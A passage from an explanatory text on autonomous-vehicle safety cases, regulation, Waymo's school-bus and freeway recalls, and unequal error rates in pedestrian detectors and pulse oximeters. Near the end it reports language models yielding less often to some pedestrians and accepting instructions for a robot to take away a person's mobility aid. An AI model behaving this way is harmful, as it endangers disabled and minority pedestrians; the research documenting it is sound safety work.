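A single miss raises the total to about 4.7 million. The detector also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is one in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. A city that checks 20 groups and wants 95% confidence in all the results together needs about 6,000 encounters with each group. Repeated images of the same person do not count as independent encounters.

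A large robotaxi fleet might have 3 million encounters within weeks, while a delivery company whose robots meet 1,000 people a day would need eight years. As with the kerb-ramp formula, the engineer also needs an independent record of who was there. It is usually cheaper to invite members of the group to a test site and stage the 3,000 encounters. The staged encounters would have to vary in clothing, equipment, light and weather about as much as encounters on the street do, or the bound would apply only to the test site.

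## Safety cases, legal duties and what a software update does to them

Before a robotaxi goes into service, its developer may have a proof about the planner, a guard that can take over the brakes, and 3,000 staged encounters without a missed pedestrian. Each covers a different part of the car under different assumptions. A safety case combines them into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe. But the argument applies to the car as it was when the developer wrote it, and robotaxi software changes many times a year. In 2025, a Waymo update that had no obvious connection with school buses made the company's cars drive past them while children were getting on and off.

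### Claims, evidence and rebuttals

A safety case starts from a *claim*, such as "the car does not pass a stopped school bus while its red lights are flashing". The *evidence* can be a proof, a test result or a log. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim and usually depends on *assumptions*. A *rebuttal* is a reason the claim might be false even if the evidence is correct. The developer has to answer it with more evidence, change the car, or openly accept the remaining risk.

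Suppose an engineer proves that the planner never drives on while the perception software reports flashing lights. The proof supports the claim about the car only if the software reports the lights whenever they flash. One rebuttal is that the software might miss the lights when the sun is low behind the bus, and the engineer could answer it with tests at sunrise.

Here is a short safety case for a robotaxi near schools at drop-off time, with illustrative figures. The top claim is that the car exposes children to no more than an acceptable risk. The developer has consulted parents and the school district and split this claim into four narrower ones.

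| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car does not pass a stopped bus with active signals | Proof that the planner waits while the software reports the signals | The software reports them | Low sun hides the lights |
| The car passes vehicles that could hide a child at no more than 4.2 m/s (9 mph) | Stopping-distance calculation and a guard that enforces the limit | The child is at least 2 metres from the car's path and runs at up to 10 km/h | A child on a scooter is faster |
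| The detector misses fewer than one visible child in 1,000 | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss | The staged encounters resemble those on the street | Few of the children used wheelchairs |
| A remote assistant's wrong answer cannot make the car pass a bus | Tests of the guard with deliberately wrong answers | The guard recognises the bus by itself | The guard uses the same camera as the planner |

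"Near schools" needs a definition too. The robotaxi in Santa Monica hit the girl just outside the signed school zone but, as NHTSA (2026) notes, within two blocks of the school. A safety case limited to that zone would not have covered the place where it hit her.

Writing the claims side by side shows how little one strong piece of evidence may contribute. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses a month. The perception software overlooks the signals in one encounter in 2,000, and the car drives past. In one encounter in 50 the software is unsure and consults a remote assistant, who gives the wrong answer one time in 100. If no guard corrects these mistakes, the expected number of illegal passes is

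10,000 × 1/2,000 + 10,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 5 + 2 = 7 a month,

even if the proof about the planner is flawless.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. The case has to be compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given application in a given environment. According to Koopman and Widen, this definition comes from a British defence standard. UL 4600 contains long lists of *prompt elements*, which are hazards and pitfalls the developer has to consider, but it sets no maximum miss rate or minimum number of test miles. One highly recommended element is to add up the risks of the whole vehicle instead of judging each hazard separately. The standard also requires independent assessment and indicators that show during operation whether the claims in the safety case still hold. One such indicator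 could be the violation rate per school bus encounter.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO can later turn into a full standard. The developer has to derive safety requirements for each component from those of the vehicle, show that the training and test data suit these requirements, analyse the component's errors, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. The specification leaves the numerical limits to the developer. This work continues after launch, when data from the road may contradict the developer's argument.

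This freedom suits a technology that changes quickly, but it also lets the company that wants to sell the car decide what "safe" means and select the evidence. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers look for ways it could cause harm.

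The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Royal Air Force Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and call them "risk cases".

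A developer can reduce the bias by paying a separate team to find rebuttals and by recording the ones nobody has answered. For the bus claim, that team would ask what could make the car move while it is waiting. This question might have led the team to the rule that caused Waymo's problem. But the team can also miss things, and there is little experimental evidence on how much such reviews improve safety.

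### Robustness as a legal duty in Europe

Two articles of the EU's AI Act make robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

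Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are possible ways to achieve this, so a run-time guard would fit well. The provider must also protect the system against attacks such as manipulated training data and inputs designed to mislead a network.

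Neither article sets a numerical threshold or requires a safety case, although a good safety case would supply much of the evidence. If an update makes a change that was not part of the original assessment plan and affects compliance, the Act requires the provider to have the system assessed again. This rule helps only if somebody notices that the change affects compliance.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Even then, Articles 9 and 15 will not apply directly to robotaxis. The Act leaves it to future rules on vehicles and aviation to take its requirements into account.

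The amendment also moved machinery, which probably includes most delivery robots, to a similar indirect route. The Commission is to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation already requires a machine whose behaviour evolves through learning to stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The machine must also keep a record of the versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. After an accident, investigators could use this record to find out which version was running.

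### Certification and recalls in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards. They don't need a federal agency's approval before a car goes on the road, but NHTSA can check afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla started commercial service in Austin with a few self-certified Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency wants to know which data Tesla relied on and how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

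The federal standards mainly test the features of conventional vehicles, so a car can meet them all and still drive past stopped school buses. NHTSA treats such behaviour as a safety defect. Koopman and Widen write that the agency looks for a specific behaviour or design fault that it can link to a pattern of losses. Historically, it has not excused a defect because the vehicle had a good overall safety record, such as a low crash rate.

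If there is a defect, the manufacturer must file a recall describing the defect and the remedy. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, without a workshop visit, sometimes before it files the recall. The filing still puts the defect on public record and gives NHTSA a basis for asking later whether the remedy was adequate.

States can act more directly where they issue permits. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) quickly revoked the company's permit. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the driving software had shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash because of a rare combination of errors involving small rounding differences. The DMV had taken only two actions against manufacturers of automated vehicles up to that point, according to the same analysis.

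### A harmless rule and a new predictor

Waymo's software includes features that stop its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how these features led to violations. They caused none until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. From then on, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to clear the way, although the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

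In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past a school bus's stop arm. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus and then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought there had probably been other incidents, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

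The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses that film passing cars. By October the cameras had recorded 12 violations by Waymo cars, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. On 29 October the district's lawyer asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem. Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that their cars were passing buses more often and had found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

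The district wrote again on 20 November. It had documented 19 violations, five of them in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software (Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025)). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Some of the five cars may still have been running the old software, because the installation took 12 days. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when students were travelling to and from school, until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. The request covered a four-hour block each morning and another each evening (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

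Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had suspended service or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). On 5 December the company announced a recall but refused to suspend service, because it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). Wayne Sneed, the school district's police chief, said that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment" (WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). A bus camera recorded another violation in December.

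The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the defect but no collisions.

### A second way to pass a bus

The remedy changed the software so that waiting for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. A different problem, a remote agent's wrong answer, led a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was picking up students on the other side of the road at 7:55 in the morning. The car's software sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited, four human drivers passed the bus. The agent answered "No", the car drove on, and the driver behind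 it followed. Another incident two days later involved a bus on a special-needs route.

The November fix may have worked as intended in the January incident. In safety-case terms, Waymo had evidence for the claim "the car no longer puts clearing the way before waiting", but protecting the children required another claim, "the car does not pass the bus", which also depended on the remote agent. An engineer who had written both claims down might have noticed the gap. NHTSA had raised the issue in December, asking in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) by what criteria the software or a remote agent could decide to proceed despite a stopped bus.

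On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles and examines whether the remedy was adequate. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

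The fix could have greatly reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 35 school weeks then passed before the query. If the incidents come from this whole period, the weekly rate could have fallen by almost three quarters and half of them would still have come after the fix. But if most of the later incidents happened before March, as the lack of citations since then may suggest, the improvement in the first months was much smaller. Settling this would take the confidential counts and the number of times the cars met a stopped bus, which NHTSA had also requested.

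### Better than a human driver

Waymo's comparison with human drivers may well be correct. Five human drivers passed the bus in January, and the recall filing shows that the company's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall. If the updated cars passed buses less often than people do, suspending them for eight hours a day could have increased illegal passes, because some passengers would have switched to cars with human drivers. Nobody had been hurt, and the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses.

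In early December 2025, however, there was little road evidence for the comparison. The fleet had received the 12 citations in about seven weeks, while driving about 14 million miles, or one per 1.2 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo needed about 3.6 million miles without a citation, almost two weeks of driving, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. To show that it had fallen by 90%, the fleet would have needed 36 million miles, or 18 weeks. Waymo made its statement 18 days after it finished installing the fix, a period that included Thanksgiving. Simulations and the cars' logs could have added evidence, but the company did not publish the comparison.

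Even a well-supported comparison would not have answered the district's concern, because Texas law requires every driver to stay stopped, whether or not others do. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also pointed out that the cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That figure concerns net risk, while the district was asking for a safety constraint. Its request would have stopped rides all over the city, not only near buses. A narrower restriction, such as keeping cars off bus routes at those times, might have met most of the concern while disrupting fewer passengers.

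### The same pattern on the freeway

In 2026 Waymo had similar trouble with construction zones. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives part of the cause as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Once again, a sensible rule had outweighed another one that mattered more in the situation. The company's first responses often failed to end the problem:

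| Problem | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Software fix; service continued | Further incidents and a recall query |
| Construction zones, April 2026 | Freeway restrictions until the company had improved how cars responded to closures | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
| Construction zones, May 2026 | Freeway driving halted to find the causes; new software; service resumed on 25 June | 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November |

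After the May incidents, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the company should explain why anyone should trust its next quick fix. He counted flooded roads as another case. Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while still developing a full remedy for that problem, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). Koopman thinks such restrictions are hard to get right because a company has to know in real time where the hazards are. He also suspects that a switch to end-to-end machine learning made the faults harder to fix, though he only poses this as a question. The autumn incidents support his main point, since they came after a fix that Waymo had taken more than a month to prepare.

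The California DMV then used a power that the school district in Austin lacked, since the district could only make a request. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV called the operations an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The restriction remains until Waymo corrects the problems. The company later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed lanes and had not yet found a remedy (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These incidents had not caused any collisions or injuries either.

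### What to check again after an update

*Change control* is the procedure by which a developer decides what to check again after a change. For each claim c in the safety case, the developer lists everything it depends on, including components, data and assumptions. Call this list D(c). If an update changes the items in a set K, the developer has to reopen every claim for which

D(c) ∩ K ≠ ∅,

meaning that at least one changed item is on the claim's list.

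The August release changed the predictor. If the list for the bus claim contained only the cameras and the rule about stopping, nobody would have reopened the claim. The predictor belonged on the list because the priority-vehicle rule used its output and could override the decision to wait. That rule's safety depended on an unstated assumption, presumably that the software would not treat a stopped school bus as a vehicle trying to get past.

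| Change | Claims to re-prove | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour predictor | Every driving rule that uses a prediction | Recorded encounters with buses, ambulances and crossing pedestrians |
| Perception network | All proofs about the network; limits on its errors | Staged encounters; calibration with new data |
| Questions to remote assistants | A wrong answer cannot override the guard | Trials with assistants, including unclear images |
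| Tyres or brakes | Stopping distance and safe set | Braking on dry and wet roads |
| New city | Assumptions about traffic law, bus signals and weather | Supervised driving there |

Some updates leave parts of the safety case valid. Retraining a neural network always invalidates a proof about it, because the proof holds for only one set of weights. But a proof about a Simplex guard remains valid when the planner changes, as long as the command limits stay the same. This is a practical reason to put the most important constraints into a guard. A guard that kept the car stationary beside a bus with active signals would have prevented the violations of autumn 2025, whatever the predictor calculated, provided the guard recognised the signals.

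The lists will be incomplete, so the developer also needs a test that does not rely on them. It can run the old and new software on the same recorded encounters and investigate every case where their decisions differ. If a new release wrongly drives on in one bus encounter in 200, 1,000 varied recordings of bus encounters have a more than 99% chance of revealing the fault. A recording stops being realistic once the new software acts differently, because the other road users in it cannot react, but the first difference is enough to flag the case for investigation.

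Conflicts between rules need their own tests. Software with 50 driving rules has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs that could conflict. Testing 100 variations of each pair takes 122,500 short simulations, which a large company can run before every release. If the driving behaviour comes from one large network, there may be no separate rules to pair, and the developer then has to construct the conflicts from traffic law and past incidents.

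### When to stop driving

A developer should decide what triggers a halt before releasing an update, while it does not yet know which answer would be convenient. A single event that contradicts something the developer has proved is enough to justify a halt, because either the proof or one of its assumptions must be wrong. Claims about rates need a threshold. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses a week and its safety case allows one illegal pass in 5,000 encounters, or an expected 0.2 a week. At that rate, a rule that halts service near buses after two illegal passes in one week would cause a false halt in 1.75% of weeks, which averages less than once in a typical school year. If a bad release raised the rate to one in 200, the rule would have a 96% chance of triggering in the first week.

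The halt should cover the conditions in which the claim failed, and the whole service only if the developer cannot identify those conditions. Stopping the service can also harm people, such as a blind passenger who takes robotaxis to work. Before resuming, the developer should reproduce the failure with the old software, show that the new software avoids it, and check the other ways the same claim could fail. After the May incidents, Waymo halted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes. The incidents in the autumn suggest it also needed more evidence that the new software worked, for instance from several weeks of driving with a person behind the wheel.

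Such a rule also depends on somebody noticing the events promptly. Waymo's first known violation was on 22 September 2025 and the first related citation came on 25 September, so a limit of two a week could have stopped service near buses seven weeks before the fix was complete. But Waymo only later recognised the first event as part of a pattern, and a car that does not recognise a bus's signals will not log a violation. The cameras on Austin's school buses did not depend on the car recognising the signals, so if Waymo had received their recordings directly, it would have had an independent count from the first week.

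## How unequal error rates become unequal protection

A safety case can show that a car's detector misses very few people on average while some groups remain much less safe around the car than others. For any group of people, the harm from missed detections is a product of four factors:

injuries = encounters × share missed until too late × share of those that end in a collision × share of collisions that injure

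Most fairness studies of pedestrian detection measure something close to the second factor, usually on single photographs. The other factors can widen or cancel a gap found in these studies.

### Who is in the data

Detectors learn from photographs in which somebody has drawn a box around each pedestrian. If a group is rare in these photographs, the developer has few examples for training or testing the detector. Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset of Mobility Aid Users*, found only one driving dataset with labels for wheelchairs, and its image collection contained 35 of them. Even if a detector found all 35, its true miss rate for wheelchair users could be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence.

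*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) reports that other well-known driving datasets, including Waymo's public one, put all pedestrians into one category. Wheelchair users may well appear in these datasets, but a developer cannot use the labels to measure how often a detector misses them.

Privacy makes better data hard to collect, because a recognisable photograph can reveal a medical condition. Both teams therefore filmed volunteers who did not need the wheelchairs, walkers and canes they used. Mohr and colleagues filmed 34 people at a campus junction, and Liu and colleagues filmed graduate students in a car park. *X-World* (2021) avoids the privacy problem by simulating people with mobility aids. In all three cases the detector learns from imitations, which may not match how experienced users sit, push and cross a road.

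### Who is missed

A detector gives each possible person a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an engineer sets the threshold below which it reports nothing. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on photographs of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. It used marked joints, such as hips and knees, to work out each person's posture, then compared miss rates across postures. With a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of people on average.

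| Comparison | Extra misses (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Legs straight and together, against legs apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight, against bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side, against from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side, against from behind | 6.3 |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden, against visible | 21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden, against visible | 12.2 |

People seen from the side are often crossing in front of the car, and people with straight legs are often waiting at the kerb. Rarity does not explain all the gaps, because the detectors missed people with straight elbows more often even though they made up three quarters of the people. A higher threshold can also widen a gap. For one detector, the extra misses for people with straight legs rose from 4.6 points with no threshold to 15.7 points at 0.75.

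The largest gap between groups concerns children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled the apparent age and gender of pedestrians in 8,311 street images by hand, then tested eight detectors on the images.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
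| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

The images contained only 591 children, but the gap between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. At night the detectors missed 63% of children and 38% of adults, although the night images included only about 70 children. They also missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men at night, while the daytime rates were almost equal.

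A small gap is a poor goal by itself. In the table, CSP has a smaller gap than Cascade R-CNN by either measure but misses almost twice as many children. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, however, found that more accurate detectors usually had smaller gaps between postures, so the relation between accuracy and equality seems to depend on which groups a study compares.

Detectors probably miss children more often because children take up fewer pixels. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested this in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* by sending different figures through the same simulated town in the same weather. The detector found small figures less often, but when they were close to the car, it was no less confident in them than in larger ones. In fog, the largest difference between body sizes shrank from 9.5 points to between 3 and 8, because the detector found everybody less often.

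### Conflicting results on skin tone

In August 2023 the press reported that pedestrian detectors were worse at finding people with dark skin. Hope (2023), in *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children*, put the difference at 7.52%, based on an early version of the study by Li, Chen and colleagues. The Engineer's *Age and race biases found in autonomous vehicle pedestrian detection systems* added King's College London's explanation that the training images mostly show people with light skin. The difference almost disappeared in the revised version of the study. Pathiraja and colleagues got different results from a single detector depending on which images they used.

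| Test | People the detectors found more easily |
|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues, early version | Light skin, by about 7.5 points |
| Li, Chen and colleagues, revised | Dark skin, by 0.44 points (not significant) |
| Pathiraja and colleagues, all photographs | Light skin |
| Pathiraja and colleagues, photographs in which everyone has the same skin tone | Dark skin, on most measures |
| Pathiraja and colleagues, simulator | No clear difference |

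The explanation about training images fits the revised results poorly, since three of the eight detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. Pathiraja and colleagues suspect that the other people in a photograph affect whom the detector finds. Skin may also matter less than clothing and light, because a clothed pedestrian shows little skin beyond the face and hands. Their simulator test is weak evidence of equality because it used only one figure for each skin tone.

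The evidence about children is therefore much stronger than the evidence about skin tone. A city should not assume that a particular car's detector is fair or unfair to dark-skinned pedestrians until someone has tested it on local streets and at night.

### People with wheelchairs and canes

Liu and colleagues trained seven detectors on their own images and measured how well each found people and classified them correctly. YOLOX, which had the best overall score, scored 72% for wheelchair users who propelled themselves, 44% for people without an aid and 9% for people with canes. Wheelchair users are therefore not hard to detect when a developer includes them in the training data. But the camera stood on a four-metre pole, and the results do not show how well a detector trained on ordinary driving data would do.

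The low score for canes is less serious than it sounds, because the detectors often mistook cane users for pedestrians without an aid, and a car brakes for both. The mistake matters, however, if the car predicts how fast someone will cross, or if a traffic light gives slow walkers more time.

A detector can also miss a person when it confuses categories. Suppose it reports only scores above 0.5 and gives a seated figure 0.25 for "pedestrian", 0.2 for "wheelchair user" and 0.2 for "walker user". The scores for a person being there add up to 0.65, but the detector reports nobody. Mohr and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which the detector falls back on the general category "pedestrian" when it cannot identify the person's mobility aid. This has little downside and could prevent such misses.

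Wheelchair users already face a higher risk from human drivers. CMAP's *Study examines the risk of road crash mortality for wheelchair users* reports that American pedestrians in wheelchairs died in crashes at a rate of 2.07 per 100,000 people a year from 2006 to 2012, 36% above the overall pedestrian rate. This is a rate per person, so it depends on how often people go out and how often cars hit them, as well as on how often a collision is fatal. Mohr and colleagues incorrectly describe the 36% as the extra mortality in collisions. If wheelchair users travel less along roads than other people, the difference in risk per kilometre is larger than 36%.

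### From a missed frame to an injury

A car takes many images, or frames, of each pedestrian, so one miss seldom matters. Suppose a detector misses 10% of frames for one group and 14% for another, and the car fails to brake in time only if the detector misses the same person in five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probabilities are 0.1⁵ and 0.14⁵, and the second group's risk is 5.4 times as high. If the detector detects each person either in every frame or in none, the second group's risk is only 1.4 times as high.

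The true ratio can also lie far outside this range, because misses may be random for one group and persistent for the other. Suppose the detector never recognises 4.4% of the second group, perhaps because they use unusual wheelchairs, and misses 10% of frames at random for everyone else. The second group's miss rate per frame is again 14%.

| Pattern of misses | First group missed in all five frames | Second group | Ratio |
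|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001% | 0.0054% | 5.4 |
| All frames or none | 10% | 14% | 1.4 |
| Random for both, plus 4.4% of the second group never seen | 0.001% | 4.4% | about 4,400 |

A detector's miss rate per frame is nearly useless for comparing the danger to two groups. To allow that comparison, researchers would have to publish how often the detector misses the same person in several consecutive frames.

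Late detection matters more at higher speeds. Suppose a detector recognises people once they fill a certain number of pixels, which happens at 40 metres for an adult 1.75 metres tall and at 27 metres for a child 1.2 metres tall. With the 0.3-second delay and braking of 5 metres per second squared used earlier, a car travelling at 8 metres per second stops within 8.8 metres, before reaching either person. At 17 metres per second (38 mph), it needs 34 metres, so it stops in time for the adult but hits the child at about 8 metres per second.

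Several parts of a real car may reduce the gap. Tracking software can keep following a person through a few missed frames, but only after the detector has found them once. In the harder of Liu and colleagues' two test videos, the trackers broke 35 true tracks into at least 407, and their success depended mainly on the detector. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so darkness affects it little, and radar works in fog, but both may return a weak signal from a small body. Cautious planning software also brakes for solid objects it cannot classify. Some misses in these studies are harmless, because the researchers count a person as found only if the detector's box overlaps the true one closely enough.

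Outsiders can rarely check for unequal error rates because companies do not usually open their software to independent tests. OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) classes the research on children and skin tone as an AI incident, while acknowledging that the companies' software differs from the software tested. "Hazard" would be more accurate, since the research describes a possible cause of injury and nobody was hit.

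Protection can also be unequal even when everyone becomes much safer. If human drivers injured 100 adults and 100 children over some distance, and robotaxis injured 5 adults and 15 children over the same distance, children would be much safer than before but still face three times the adults' risk. Waymo's published record does not list children separately, so it could not show such a difference.

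### Language models that decide who may cross

Some researchers use general language models to make driving decisions, hoping they will bring common sense to unusual situations. The models may also reproduce human prejudice. In an American field study by Tara Goddard and colleagues (2015), Black pedestrians waited about 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross.

*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would stop a car for different pedestrians. The researchers had an image model describe photographs of real streets where somebody wanted to cross, checked the descriptions by hand and kept 3,157. They then added one fact about the pedestrian, such as gender, religion or disability, so any difference in the models' answers must come from the added words. Qwen-3,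 a small open model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians of unstated gender, 61% of women and only 10% of people described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of people described as paralysed and at least 99.6% of people in every other disability category. For GPT-4o, most differences were not significant, and some of the significant ones were as small as half a percentage point.

The word "paralysed" may have suggested somebody who was not about to move, so the result may partly be a misunderstanding. But a car that made the same mistake would still drive on in front of a wheelchair user.

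The study could not change one fact at a time in photographs, so it compared image models' decisions to stop with their own guesses about the pedestrian's identity. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and for none it classified as very dark-skinned. This test is weaker because the scenes also differ in other ways. All four image models stopped too rarely to be allowed to drive, with median rates between 1% and 30%. Most of the models in the study were small, and none controlled a car.

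Andrew Hundt and colleagues reported in 2022 that a simulated robot, told to put "the criminal" in a box, chose blocks with Black men's faces more often than blocks with white men's. In a 2024 study, Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues found that language models accepted instructions for a robot to take away a person's mobility aid. A safeguard that only prevents collisions would allow both actions.

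Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing identity from the description before the model decides, since most models stopped more often without it. But a car without information about disability cannot give a slow walker more time. A better design might send that information only to the part that predicts walking speed. The design also has to be testable. The researchers had to leave GPT-4o out of the image test because it refused to guess people's identity from photographs.

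### A biased sensor inside a control loop

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the blood's oxygen level by comparing how much red and infrared light passes through the finger. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports experiments on pigs in which skin pigment made the red signal respond less to changes in oxygen. When the oxygen level falls, the reading then falls too little.

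In hospital records of patients with pulse oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, blood samples showed a true oxygen saturation below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients, according to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors. A hospital might send such a patient home because the reading looks acceptable.

How much skin color affects a pulse oximeter's readings depends on the device. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* notes that most hospital studies mix devices from several manufacturers. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* combined nine studies of one device and found a significant difference of only 0.28 points, at low saturations. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* compared 34 oximeters and found that 11 read higher for people with dark skin than for people with light skin.

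With a manual device, a nurse may notice that a patient looks worse than the number and order a blood test. Some ventilators and devices for premature babies instead adjust the oxygen supply automatically to keep the reading at a target r. If the sensor adds an error b to the true saturation x, the controller makes x + b equal to r, and therefore

x = r − b

A perfect controller therefore holds the patient at the wrong level. The Masimo paper summarises a study of COVID-19 patients that measured the average error at true saturations of 85% to 89%. The last column applies these errors to a controller with a 91% target, which is within the range doctors use for some patients with chronic lung disease.

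| Patients | Average overestimate (points) | True saturation at a reading of 91% |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.4 | 88.6% |
| Black | 3.9 | 87.1% |
| Asian | 5.8 | 85.2% |

The display shows 91% for all three, so the nurse no longer sees the discrepancy that might have been a warning. An engineer could correctly prove that the reading never falls below 90%, and a run-time guard that uses the same sensor would not detect the problem either. Raising the target for everybody would be unsafe because too much oxygen can damage a premature baby's eyes. A controller could instead require an occasional blood sample and use it to correct the target for each patient.

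Regulation has been slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test on people with a range of skin tones. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, only a quarter of the agency's clearance summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft still not final in April 2026, would recommend larger studies, two separate measures of skin tone and a label for devices that prove comparable performance (FDA). Even the final version would not bind manufacturers, because it would contain only recommendations.

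The comparison of 34 oximeters suggests that the change would be large. With 24 test subjects, 28 devices met the 2017 international standard, 22 met the FDA's 2013 criterion, and one met the criteria the researchers expected from the new guidance. More devices passed with larger test groups, and the FDA expects that some devices already on sale will qualify. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports a warning by Michael Lipnick and colleagues that the rules could have unintended negative consequences unless the agency refines them. One would be a shortage of affordable oximeters, which would hurt patients of every skin tone.

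### Robustness for the easy cases

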